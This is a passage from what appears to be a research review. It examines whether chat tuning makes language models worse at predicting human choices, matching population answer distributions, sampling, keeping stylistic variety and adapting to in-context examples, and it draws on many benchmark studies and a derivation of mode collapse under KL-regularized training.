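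These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to predict an individual from a demographic profile. But the test may understate how much a description can help, because each transcript also contains the person's earlier choices. Once the model has seen someone take fifty gambles, their age probably adds little to what it can infer about their attitude to risk. Measuring the benefit on each person's first few choices would be fairer and closer to how researchers use personas in surveys, where the model usually has only the description.

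### Bargaining partners and one-off choices

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that the effect of tuning depends on whether people have a history with each other. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a chat-tuned model from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of game:

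- In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round.
- In persuasion, a seller describes a product of high or low quality, and a buyer decides whether to buy. This repeats for 20 rounds.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller alternate price offers for one item.
- In repeated matrix games, two players make simultaneous choices for ten rounds. One of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

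Shapira and colleagues measured how well the model's probabilities for the possible answers, such as "accept" and "reject", correlated with people's decisions. They also tested the models on matrix games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries. The table gives the number of pairs in which the base model predicted people better, then the number in which the chat-tuned model did.

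| Decisions | All rounds | First or only round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 to 4 | 32 to 61 | 82 to 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 to 4 | 23 to 30 | 31 to 8 |
| Negotiation | 25 to 1 | 33 to 39 | 56 to 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 to 13 | – | – |
| One-shot matrix games | – | 14 to 57 | – |
| Lotteries | – | 28 to 62 | – |

The base models won 213 of 235 comparisons over all rounds of the four repeated games. Four games and 120 model pairs made 480 comparisons possible, but Shapira and colleagues dropped those in which either model put too little probability on valid answers or neither model predicted people even moderately well. Other cutoffs gave similar results.

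The format of the prompt doesn't explain the difference. Base models still won five to one when both models received the same plain text. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation even when the models were told to predict what a human would do. Answering as the Assistant is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the chat-tuned models did badly.

Win counts measure how consistent a difference is, but not how big. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was large, rising from 0.22 for the smallest models to 0.36 for the largest. In the repeated matrix games, it was only 0.04 to 0.11. This may be why base models win so often here even though Binz and colleagues found only a small average effect for economic games.

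Shapira and colleagues think tuning makes models "normative", so that the models predict what people should do instead of what people actually do. People bluff and retaliate over many rounds, but their one-off choices are closer to textbook answers. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The chat-tuned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models.

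This explanation combines two meanings of "normative". Shapira and colleagues say that human raters reward cooperative and fair answers, but the equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to betray the other player. A model can't move toward both in that game. Practice at solving textbook problems could explain the results on one-shot games even if the model has no preference for approved behavior.

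Another possibility is that the chat-tuned models make less use of what they have seen of the player. They were slightly ahead in the first round and far behind afterwards. If tuning had only given the right kind of player a lower starting weight, they should have done worse in the first round and then caught up. The observed pattern fits Kang and colleagues' theory that tuned models fail to bind to the person they are reading about. Making less use of past behavior could also explain why tuned models did better on Shapira and colleagues' lotteries but worse on risky choices in Psych-201. Shapira and colleagues presented each lottery on its own, whereas the Psych-201 transcripts include the participant's previous choices.

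Shapira and colleagues also argue that tuning can't simply have damaged the models, because damaged models would do worse everywhere. This rules out uniform damage, but tuning could still improve predictions for textbook problems while worsening them for long interactions. The participants played against language models, usually without knowing it, so their games may differ somewhat from games between two people.

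### Questions that divide people

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models predict the answers of whole groups. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and gambles. If 70% of a group choose A and 30% choose B, the model should predict that split.

The score uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the true split is 70% and 30%, a prediction of 80% and 20% is 0.1 away, and an even split is 0.2 away. The prediction has half the error of an even split, so it would score about 50 out of 100. A prediction of 90% and 10% would score 0 because it is as far from the true split as an even split is.

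Across 13 pairs of models, chat tuning improved predictions on questions where people agreed and worsened them where people were divided. The gain reached 40 points on the questions with the most agreement and shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.94). It disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means people are evenly spread over the options. With two options, that is a split of roughly 76% to 24%.

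This looks like the overconfidence seen on stories and conversations, but the base models' advantage on divisive questions may have little to do with knowledge of people. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers, without any information about people, will be nearly right whenever they are evenly split. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 1.2 overall, barely better than such a model, and the best base model scored 15.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best chat-tuned model in the test, scored 40.8.

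Hu and colleagues also got predictions from base and chat-tuned models in different ways. For base models, they used the probability of each answer's letter. For chat-tuned models, they asked what percentage of the group would choose each option, because letter probabilities gave far worse predictions, with many scores well below zero. They estimate that tuning raised the score by 4.7 points on average, with a 6.5-point gain from better instruction following and other direct effects, minus a 1.7-point loss from lower entropy. But the 6.5-point gain also includes any benefit of asking for percentages, so we can't conclude from it that tuning improved the model's ability to predict the next token.

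The five top models that Hu and colleagues tested scored lower when predicting the answers of specific groups than when predicting those of the general population on the same questions. Scores fell by 1.3 to 4.6 points on average, and by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were. The study used questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop may be smaller on typical questions.

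The clearest evidence against a general loss comes from a benchmark about facts instead of opinions. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović et al., 2025) tested whether models know real frequencies in the US population, such as the chance that a person of a given age, sex and income has diabetes. It compared five base models with their chat-tuned versions on 94 tasks that each specified two to five characteristics. The chat-tuned version did at least as well overall in every pair. Tuning often raised a task's score from zero, but it made some tasks worse, especially for DeepSeek and Gemma 3.

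None of the models did well. The best open models averaged 17 out of 100 on these tasks when Plečko and colleagues read the probabilities the models assigned to the answers, and 33 when they asked the models to state a probability. Giving the national average for every group would have scored 46 on the subset of tasks used to test commercial models. The benchmark measures knowledge about people, which is different from predicting what a particular person will say or do. Still, it shows that chat tuning doesn't make every kind of prediction about people worse.

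### Knowing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can correctly describe how often people give each answer without giving those answers at the same rates itself. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 runs, but gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of runs.

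The coin-like tasks don't test much knowledge, because the prompt already contains the distribution the model has to describe. A test on 100 opinion-survey questions is more informative. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different people, and separately asked it once for the overall percentages. The simulated people's answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 for the stated percentages. GPT-4o therefore had much more information about public opinion than its answers in character showed.

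Base models are better at sampling, though not good at it. On a set of five simple distributions, the average distance from the target rose after tuning from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo-2, it rose at every stage:

| OLMo-2 after | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.24 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.32 |
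| Direct preference optimization | 0.41 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.44 |

Extra training alone doesn't cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 pretrained on trillions more tokens, mostly for coding, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the original base model's.

*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that the error is already in the model's probabilities before sampling. When the prompt described a coin that comes up heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest chat-tuned model in the study, gave heads a probability of 68%. The best method without further training removed only 19% of the error across the tests. One to three hours of training on a single GPU improved sampling substantially, even for types of distribution absent from the training, and lowered the probability of heads in the coin example to 4%.

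By this report's definition, tuning has changed the predictor if it changes these probabilities, even if the model can still state the right percentages when asked. But asking the model to flip a coin also tests how well the Assistant follows an unusual instruction. Completing the transcript of a real experiment, as in Psych-201, is closer to predicting people, and the measured losses on that task were much smaller.

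### Training on human choices

Post-training can also make a model better at predicting people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. On experiments outside its training data, its fit to people improved by a d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), about twice the size of the loss from reasoning training. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

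Some of this gain may come from learning how the transcripts work, since the new experiments used the same format. SimBench used a different format, and the fine-tuning still raised the Llama 3.1 70B base model's score from 1.2 to 8.5. Unlike chat tuning, the fine-tuning helped most on questions that divide people. A version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters improved more, from 4.1 to 14.5, so the benefit doesn't depend on a large model.

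*Cross-Centaur* (2026) extends this approach by training a model across several tasks. It reports that the model predicted individuals' choices better than both Centaur and Qwen models without such training in nearly every comparison. Asking the untrained models to reason first, or giving them numerical hints about a participant's behavior, didn't help. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also extends the approach with Chiron, a model fine-tuned to predict both individual choices and the distribution of a population's answers. In simulated social science experiments, Chiron reduced the error in estimating effect sizes by 82% to 94%.

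The choice of training data seems to matter. Plečko and colleagues fine-tuned two chat-tuned models on 2,500 short stories about people whose characteristics matched real survey data, but the models did not consistently improve on the team's benchmark. They were trained to predict every word of a story, not only the words about health or drug use. Psych-101 is also far larger, with roughly 60,000 participants, and it records their actual choices.

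## How varied the output is when a model imitates many writers

In a realistic simulated population, people differ from one another as much as real people do. Role-play tests that score one reply at a time can't measure this variation. Chat-tuned models usually produce less varied text than their base models, but many of the experiments that found this used requests addressed to the Assistant. A model could give less varied replies as the Assistant and still simulate other writers and characters well.

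### Three meanings of variety

"Variety" can mean how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same prompt many times, or how much they differ across the people it imitates. Neither kind guarantees that the answers vary the way real people's do. Researchers can check that only by comparing the answers with human data.

Suppose that 40% of the office workers in a city commute by train, 30% by bus, 20% by car and 10% by bicycle. A model plays 1,000 of these workers, and all of them say they take the train. A judge who reads a single interview has no reason to object, since the train is the most common choice, but the full set of answers leaves out the 60% of workers who commute by bus, car or bicycle.

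More randomness could correct the totals while leaving individual workers' answers wrong. If the model ignored the workers' descriptions and drew each answer at random with the right probabilities, the city would have the right number of cyclists. But a worker whose description mentions biking to the office every day would still have a 40% chance of being shown taking the train.

For numerical answers, the total variance is the variance within each person's repeated answers, averaged across people, plus the variance between people's averages. If half the people in a population each average 2 on a five-point scale and the other half each average 4, the variance between people is 1. If each person's repeated answers have a variance of 0.5, the total is 1.5. A model could produce the same total by giving every simulated person an average of 3 and a variance of 1.5, even though those people would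 all be alike.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

Li and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, such as one asking for the main differences between Python and JavaScript. They adjusted the sampling so that the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 2 had about equally varied wording overall. On average, 60% of the chat-tuned model's answers to a prompt still contained the same 10-gram (a run of ten consecutive words or word pieces), and about a quarter contained the same 25-gram, which is roughly a sentence.

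Li and colleagues then lined up the answers with a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The chat-tuned model's answers shared passages in the same order, with freer text in between, and overlapped most near the beginning and the end. The base model's answers didn't show this pattern. Li and colleagues think these "anchor spans" help the model plan, because it can write toward a passage it is likely to reach. This explanation is less certain than the repetition itself, since a model might also repeat a passage simply because training rewarded it.

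*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned versions strongly favored 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. On a standard measure of distance from an even spread, most of the tuned versions were about ten or more times as far from even as the base model.

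West and Potts raised the temperature until each tuned 8B model had at least as much entropy as the base model, but the tuned models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's. Much of the added probability went to outputs that weren't valid answers.

The one exception was when the 70B models had to list ten random numbers in a row. Three of the four tuned versions spread the numbers more evenly than the base model did, partly by avoiding repetition. Truly random lists of this kind most often contain three repeats, as the base model's did, but the tuned models' lists most often contained none.

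Being predictable is a disadvantage in games like rock paper scissors. West and Potts had the models play it against a program that used their probabilities to choose the best reply. The 70B base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's own chat-tuned version won 17% and lost 67%.

These tests measure variety across repeated answers, not how well a model matches people. People tend to pick 7 and avoid repeats when they try to be random, so a model that predicts people well shouldn't spread its numbers evenly. To show that tuning made the match worse, one would need to know how often people choose each number.

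West and Potts also collected four-line poems from the 70B models. Of five poems about coffee by Meta's chat-tuned version, three open with the line "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". All five of its poems about sleep begin with "Softly". In each of four small contests, human judges chose a base model's poem as the most original and a tuned model's poem as the most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). If the people who rate answers for preference training have similar tastes, their ratings would push models toward pleasant and predictable poems.

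### Styles across many texts

Measuring variety across writers requires a different test, because the model has to keep the styles of many source texts distinct. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) uses a method the linguist Douglas Biber developed in the 1980s. A program counts 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in each text and combines those that tend to occur together into six dimensions. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are common in stories, so a text with many of each scores as more narrative. Dimension 1 runs from involved, conversational language to dense information, and dimension 4 measures open persuasion.

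The texts came from a collection of contemporary British English that ranges from press reports to romance novels. Each model received the first 500 words of a text and wrote a continuation, which the researchers compared with the author's own. Authors also change style partway through a text, so the benchmark takes this into account. For each dimension,

b = (average of human score − model score) / SE

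where SE is the standard error of the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. The overall score combines the six values of b as if they were the sides of a box and b's total the length of its diagonal.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best. Its continuations were about as close in style to the human continuations as the two parts of the human texts were to each other. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on dimension 3. On that dimension, nearly every other model used too many explicit references and too few words that depend on the shared situation, such as "here" and "yesterday". Most models also made the texts denser and less conversational.

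The chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts. Its continuations of these clustered around −30 on dimension 1, the informational end, and 7.5 on dimension 4, while the base model's continuations were more spread out. In GPT-3.5, tuning mainly changed fiction and had little effect on press and academic texts. The GPT-3.5 comparison is imperfect, though, because the version used as the base model had already gone through some preference training.

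The benchmark's scores can miss crowding because they measure only the average shift. If two human texts score −10 and 10 and the model's continuations both score 0, the average shift is zero and the model gets a perfect score, although its continuations have lost all the variety between the texts. Milička and colleagues saw the crowding only because they also plotted each text separately.

Sampling temperature had no systematic effect on style in this test. At a temperature of 0, a model always continues a given text the same way, but its continuations of different texts can still differ in style as much as they do at a temperature of 1. A lack of variety across repeated answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell writers apart.

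The base models continued the text, whereas the chat-tuned models needed an instruction to keep the same style. Without one, they tended to summarize the text or answer questions in it. So the crowding could come from the Assistant imitating writers poorly, as in the role-play tests. The shifts were much larger in Czech than in English, but no base model worked well enough in Czech to show how much of this was due to tuning.

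### Populations of described people

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested how varied whole simulated populations are. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each persona. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people in the United States, treating each set of 44 answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space.

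The study used three measures. Coverage is the share of real participants who have at least one simulated person nearby, where "nearby" depends on how close other real participants are. Clustering is about 0.5 when the points are scattered naturally and approaches 1 as they form tight groups. Complexity is the estimated number of independent ways in which neighboring people differ. The table shows some of the results.

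| Population | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

None of the models matched people on all three measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, which its developers trained on characters from literature, gave the middle answer 84% of the time. The output of MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, varied a lot, but almost none of that variation resembled the variation among real people. Adding more personas hardly helped.

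The five models that followed their persona descriptions most faithfully also exaggerated the differences between people. Personas told to be high on a trait differed from those told to be low by 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. If real scores followed a bell curve and one sorted people into thirds by their own scores, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists already consider a difference of 2 "huge", but that standard is for ordinary group differences, such as those between men and women. These groups differ by design, so comparing them with 2 overstates the exaggeration.

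In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that simulated people became more alike, both in their behavior and in the models' internal activity, as their personas were made more complex.

Xiao and colleagues didn't test any base models, so their study can't show whether chat tuning caused these problems. The personas also included deliberately unusual combinations of attributes from many countries, so their differences from the American participants may be real. The study does show that further role-play training isn't a reliable remedy. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when such training turned Llama-3.1-8B into CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 to 0.38 over two stages of it for Qwen3-32B.

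### Why training on rewards narrows the output

Korbak and colleagues' formula for training with a drift penalty, which came up earlier as a Bayesian update, also explains the loss of variety.

With p for the starting model, r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty, as before, training looks for the model q that maximizes

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the average reward of q's answers. KL(q ‖ p), the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over those answers, measures how far q has moved from p. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Now define

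p′(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x) = β[log p′(x) − log p(x) + log Z]. Substituting this into J makes the terms with log p cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p′)

as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows. Since β log Z is the same for every q and the KL term can't be negative, the best possible q is p′ itself. Each answer's probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

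Suppose three answers start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. If the penalty strength β is 0.25, the first answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(4), about 54.6, from 0.5 to 27.3, while the other two stay at 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 27.8 gives the first answer 98.2%, the second 1.1% and the third 0.7%. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.10 nats. If people give these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the model's average log loss on their answers rises from 1.03 to 2.35 nats. With a stronger penalty of β = 1, the first answer would get only 73%.

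A model can lose variety even when several answers are equally good. Answers with the same reward keep their starting ratio, so if two correct answers start at 9% and 1% and training removes everything else, they end up at 90% and 10%. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that under common settings the objective causes the narrowing, whatever algorithm optimizes it. They change the rewards so that all the high-scoring answers get substantial probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to narrow to maximizing the average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting that pressure.

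Even a perfect measure of what people prefer wouldn't prevent this loss of variety. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a question on which 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, training would make the model give that answer every time. In the standard model of preferences, a 51% majority corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.04. If the two answers start out equally likely, the trained model would give the more popular one 54% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 0.25, but 98% of the time with β = 0.01. Even a model that gave it exactly 51% of the time could predict writers poorly, because the share of raters who prefer an answer isn't the share of people who would write it.

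The penalty also doesn't directly protect the model's ability to imitate other writers, because training measures it only on answers to a set of prompts, which for a chat assistant are mostly users' requests. Training also usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the penalty can't restore any variety that fine-tuning removed.

### Which training stage removes the variety

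Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7B version of Olmo 3 through three training routes. The Think route produces a model that reasons before answering, and the Instruct route produces one that answers directly. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

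| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety, although it involves no reward. The Think model's training answers came from just two other AI models, and a model that learns to match a narrow set of answers produces less varied output. The Instruct model continued from the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint but learned from a broader mix of sources. It regained about 40% of the lost variety before preference training removed much of it again.

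The reward formula therefore explains only part of the loss of variety in Olmo 3. Even without a drift penalty, RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety. Rewards push toward a narrow result, but training can stop long before reaching it. RL-Zero's models were also much less reliable, solving 50–61% of a set of school math problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

Models trained with other recipes lose variety at other stages. In West and Potts' tests, the version of Llama 3.1 with only supervised fine-tuning was usually closest to the base model. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares the answers of 105 models with those of people, cites earlier work that attributes the similarity of a model's answers to preference training. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that the training data matter as much as the method, and so that no one stage is responsible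 in every model.

Some of the lost variety consists of errors. A base model that gets half its answers wrong will get them wrong in many different ways. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on one coding test, while 57–64% remained on math and 83% on a test of following instructions. Making fewer errors improves an assistant, but it doesn't necessarily improve a model meant to predict people.

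Variety in vocabulary was a poor measure of this narrowing. On creative writing prompts, the Think model's stories became more varied in vocabulary (from 0.23 to 0.80 on one scale) but less varied in meaning (from 0.54 to 0.20). A language model judge still chose them over the base model's stories more than 97% of the time.

### A narrow default that readers prefer

*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, July 2026) compared advice from three frontier models with popular human replies to 1,280 situations on Reddit. A language model sorted the replies into five approaches, such as constructive support, constructive challenge and neutral practical help. Constructive support made up 46% of the human replies and 91–99.8% of the models' replies. The effective number of approaches (the exponential of the entropy) was 3.87 for people and at most 1.45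 for the models.

In the same study, the share of constructive support rose from 27% in Olmo 3's base model to 70% after supervised fine-tuning and 78% after direct preference optimization, then fell slightly to 74% in the final Instruct model. Three language models served as judges. All three sets of judgments showed a rise in support, but only one showed an overall loss of variety.

Kumar and colleagues then trained the Instruct model to imitate the human replies. This raised its effective number of approaches from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for people on the same situations. Its choice of approach for a given situation still agreed only weakly with the human reply. Agreement beyond chance rose from 0.08 to about 0.21, where 1 is perfect. So the model could reproduce the overall variety of human advice, but it poorly matched when people were supportive and when they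 were blunt.

In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each imitating model's replies above the original Instruct model's only about a quarter of the time, both for what the person seeking advice would want now and for what would help in the long run. When the imitating models tried to challenge that person as the human writers had, they often sounded cynical instead. Developers who train on such rankings would have good reason to keep the default model's narrow range of advice, and no single rater would notice that everyone was getting the same kind.

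Variety and quality don't always conflict. Kumar and colleagues trained another model on those of its own replies whose approach was close to the human one, then rewarded it for good advice. A second group of 159 raters ranked it above the original 56% of the time for long-term help and about half the time for immediate appeal. They also thought it somewhat more likely to do harm. But this model had learned to give better advice, and neither group of raters judged whether a reply was what a person would probably have written.

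### What low variety shows about the predictor

When a prompt calls for the Assistant, nearly all of the mixture's weight is on the Assistant, so the output varies roughly as much as that one character does. A hundred similar answers about Python therefore show that the Assistant has settled habits. A model would give such answers even if tuning had changed only its default character. Most of the evidence from repeated answers comes from prompts like this, including the random numbers, the poems and the 15 tasks for Olmo 3.

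Low variety is evidence of poor prediction when the model should be predicting someone else. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) connects variety to log loss through the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are the same. It proves that the square root of the KL divergence between a model and its target limits the difference between their collision probabilities. A model with close to the lowest possible log loss on people's text must therefore have about as much variety as that text.

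In the earlier example, people write three tokens 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, so the collision probability (the chance that two people write the same token) is 37.5%. For the overconfident model, which gives the tokens 90%, 5% and 5%, it is 81.5%. But a model can have the right amount of variety without predicting people well. A model that gives 25%, 50% and 25% also has a collision probability of 37.5%, although it favors the wrong token.

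*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that output can be too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the data, and reports that fine-tuning can correct either problem. The base models in the Reddit test may have been too varied, since they had a higher loss on their own comments than on people's. Some of the variety that tuning removes may therefore be variety that people's writing never had.

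A direct test would have both models in a matched pair continue the same human text many times, again with no sign of the Assistant in the prompt. A novel or forum post has only one real continuation, so researchers would also need many people to continue the same text. They could then measure whether tuning moved the model's variety toward or away from the human level. The result may differ from what the Assistant's repetitive answers suggest, because the extra confidence that Li and colleagues measured appeared mainly on the models' own text.

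## Whether examples in the prompt bring other writers back

If chat tuning mainly lowers the starting weight a model gives to other writers, putting samples of a writer's work in the prompt should bring that writer back. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls this ability to shift toward a new source in-context steerability. It found that chat-tuned models usually have less of it than their base models, even though they are at least as good at learning an ordinary task from examples. Overconfidence seems to cause much of the gap. In one of the three models tested, the gap is small enough that lower starting weights for other writers could explain it.

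### What examples should do

Suppose a text can have only two authors, a columnist and the Assistant, and each example in the prompt is a short piece by the columnist. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a good model of the columnist gives each piece a probability of 0.5, and that the Assistant would write it with a probability of 0.1. Each example then multiplies the odds that the columnist is the author by five.

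The table shows the probability that three invented models give to the columnist's next piece. The base model starts with odds of 1 to 10 on the columnist, and the reweighted model starts with 1 to 10,000. The damaged model also starts with 1 to 10 but gives the columnist's pieces a probability of only 0.4.

| Examples in the prompt | Base model | Reweighted model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
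| 0 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

After two examples, the reweighted model looks much worse than the damaged one. After ten, it performs as well as the base model, while the damaged model will stay at 0.40 no matter how many examples it gets.

Arora and colleagues' results for unsafe behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B, described earlier, look like the reweighted case. In practice, adding examples helps only up to a point, because many of the models they tested got worse as the prompt approached the maximum length the model could handle.

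Coin flips are a simpler case, because the correct prediction is known exactly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models a record of flips and measured the probability they assigned to heads on the next one. Every model started with a bias toward heads. Describing an unfair coin in the prompt mostly didn't change the base models' predictions, which stayed at about 60–80% heads, while the chat-tuned models did slightly better. Examples worked better than descriptions, with as few as three flips bringing both the base and chat-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the true odds, though even 100 flips didn't bring them all the way. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to poor starting expectations.

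They also tested how quickly the models discount earlier flips. In a sequence of 100 flips, the coin came up heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. They fitted a number γ, which multiplies the weight of all earlier flips each time a new one is added. A model with γ = 1 weights every flip equally, and a model with a lower γ relies on about the last 1/(1 − γ) flips. For Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.88 before chat tuning and 0.47 after, so the model went from relying on about eight flips to about two. Gemma 2 2B also discounted earlier flips faster after tuning (γ fell from 0.49 to 0.31), but Mistral 7B discounted them more slowly (γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91).

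A model that relies on the last two flips can't form a stable estimate of the coin's bias, however long the record is. If something similar happens with writers, more samples of their writing won't help much, even if the model has kept everything it knew about them. This would also fit the results of the bargaining games, where chat-tuned models fell behind once there was a history to learn from. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from three pairs of small models whose results don't agree, and a model should give earlier flips less weight when the coin changes halfway through.

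### More than 90 sources to imitate

Sorensen and colleagues built a much broader test, Spectrum Suite, with more than 90 tasks from over 40 datasets. Many tasks contain the answers of one person, such as someone responding to a survey, rating movies or judging whether comments are hateful. Others contain texts of one type, such as haikus, or random draws from a distribution. Each prompt has a short description and some examples from one source, and the model has to predict that source's next output.

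The researchers compared the base and chat-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured log loss after each number of examples, from one up to a maximum that depended on the task, and averaged the results. The base models received plain text. For the chat-tuned models, they tried the same plain text and two chat formats, and kept whichever worked best for each model. Llama did best with the plain text, while Gemma and Qwen did best with a chat format that explained the task in detail.

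The table counts the comparisons in which tuning made a significant difference. In the two accuracy rows, the published counts add up to one less than the total.

| Measure | Comparisons | Worse after tuning | No clear difference | Better after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions with fixed options | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on these questions, Gemma and Qwen | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
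| Loss on these questions, Llama | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Loss on free text | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Accuracy on ordinary capability tasks | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Two of the seven accuracy gains were in predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what preference training teaches.

Chat tuning made the models worse at predicting even another chatbot, which should have been easier for them. In one free-text task, the prompt contained several of that chatbot's replies, and the model had to predict the next one. Tuning raised the loss per reply from 125 to 259 nats for Gemma, from 124 to 169 for Qwen and from 133 to 149 for Llama. The tuned models seem to have learned to be one particular assistant, which made it harder for them to predict a different one.

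### Learning a task and adopting a source

The last row of the table shows that tuning didn't make the models worse at using examples in general. It covers eight standard benchmarks, including science questions, reading comprehension and judging whether a movie review is positive.

If a prompt contains ten movie reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", the examples mostly identify the task. The right label for the next review hardly depends on who labeled the others, so a model can do well with a strong expectation about the correct answer. But people answer the same survey question differently, and a person's earlier answers may be the only evidence of what kind of person they are. The model has to consider many possible people and adjust how likely each one is after every answer, which is harder if it strongly expects one correct answer.

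Other experiments fit this distinction. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) reports that the chat-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B did much better than the base version at sorting bank customers' questions into categories when both were given the same examples. The base version was close to guessing with up to five examples per category, and it was still improving between 50 and 70 examples.

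*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested whether models accept a statement in the prompt that contradicts what they learned in training. Base models usually did so at least as often as chat-tuned ones, although the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed with such statements 18.1% more than its base version. This somewhat supports the idea that a prompt is less likely to override a tuned model's expectations, but accepting a false claim is very different from adopting someone's style.

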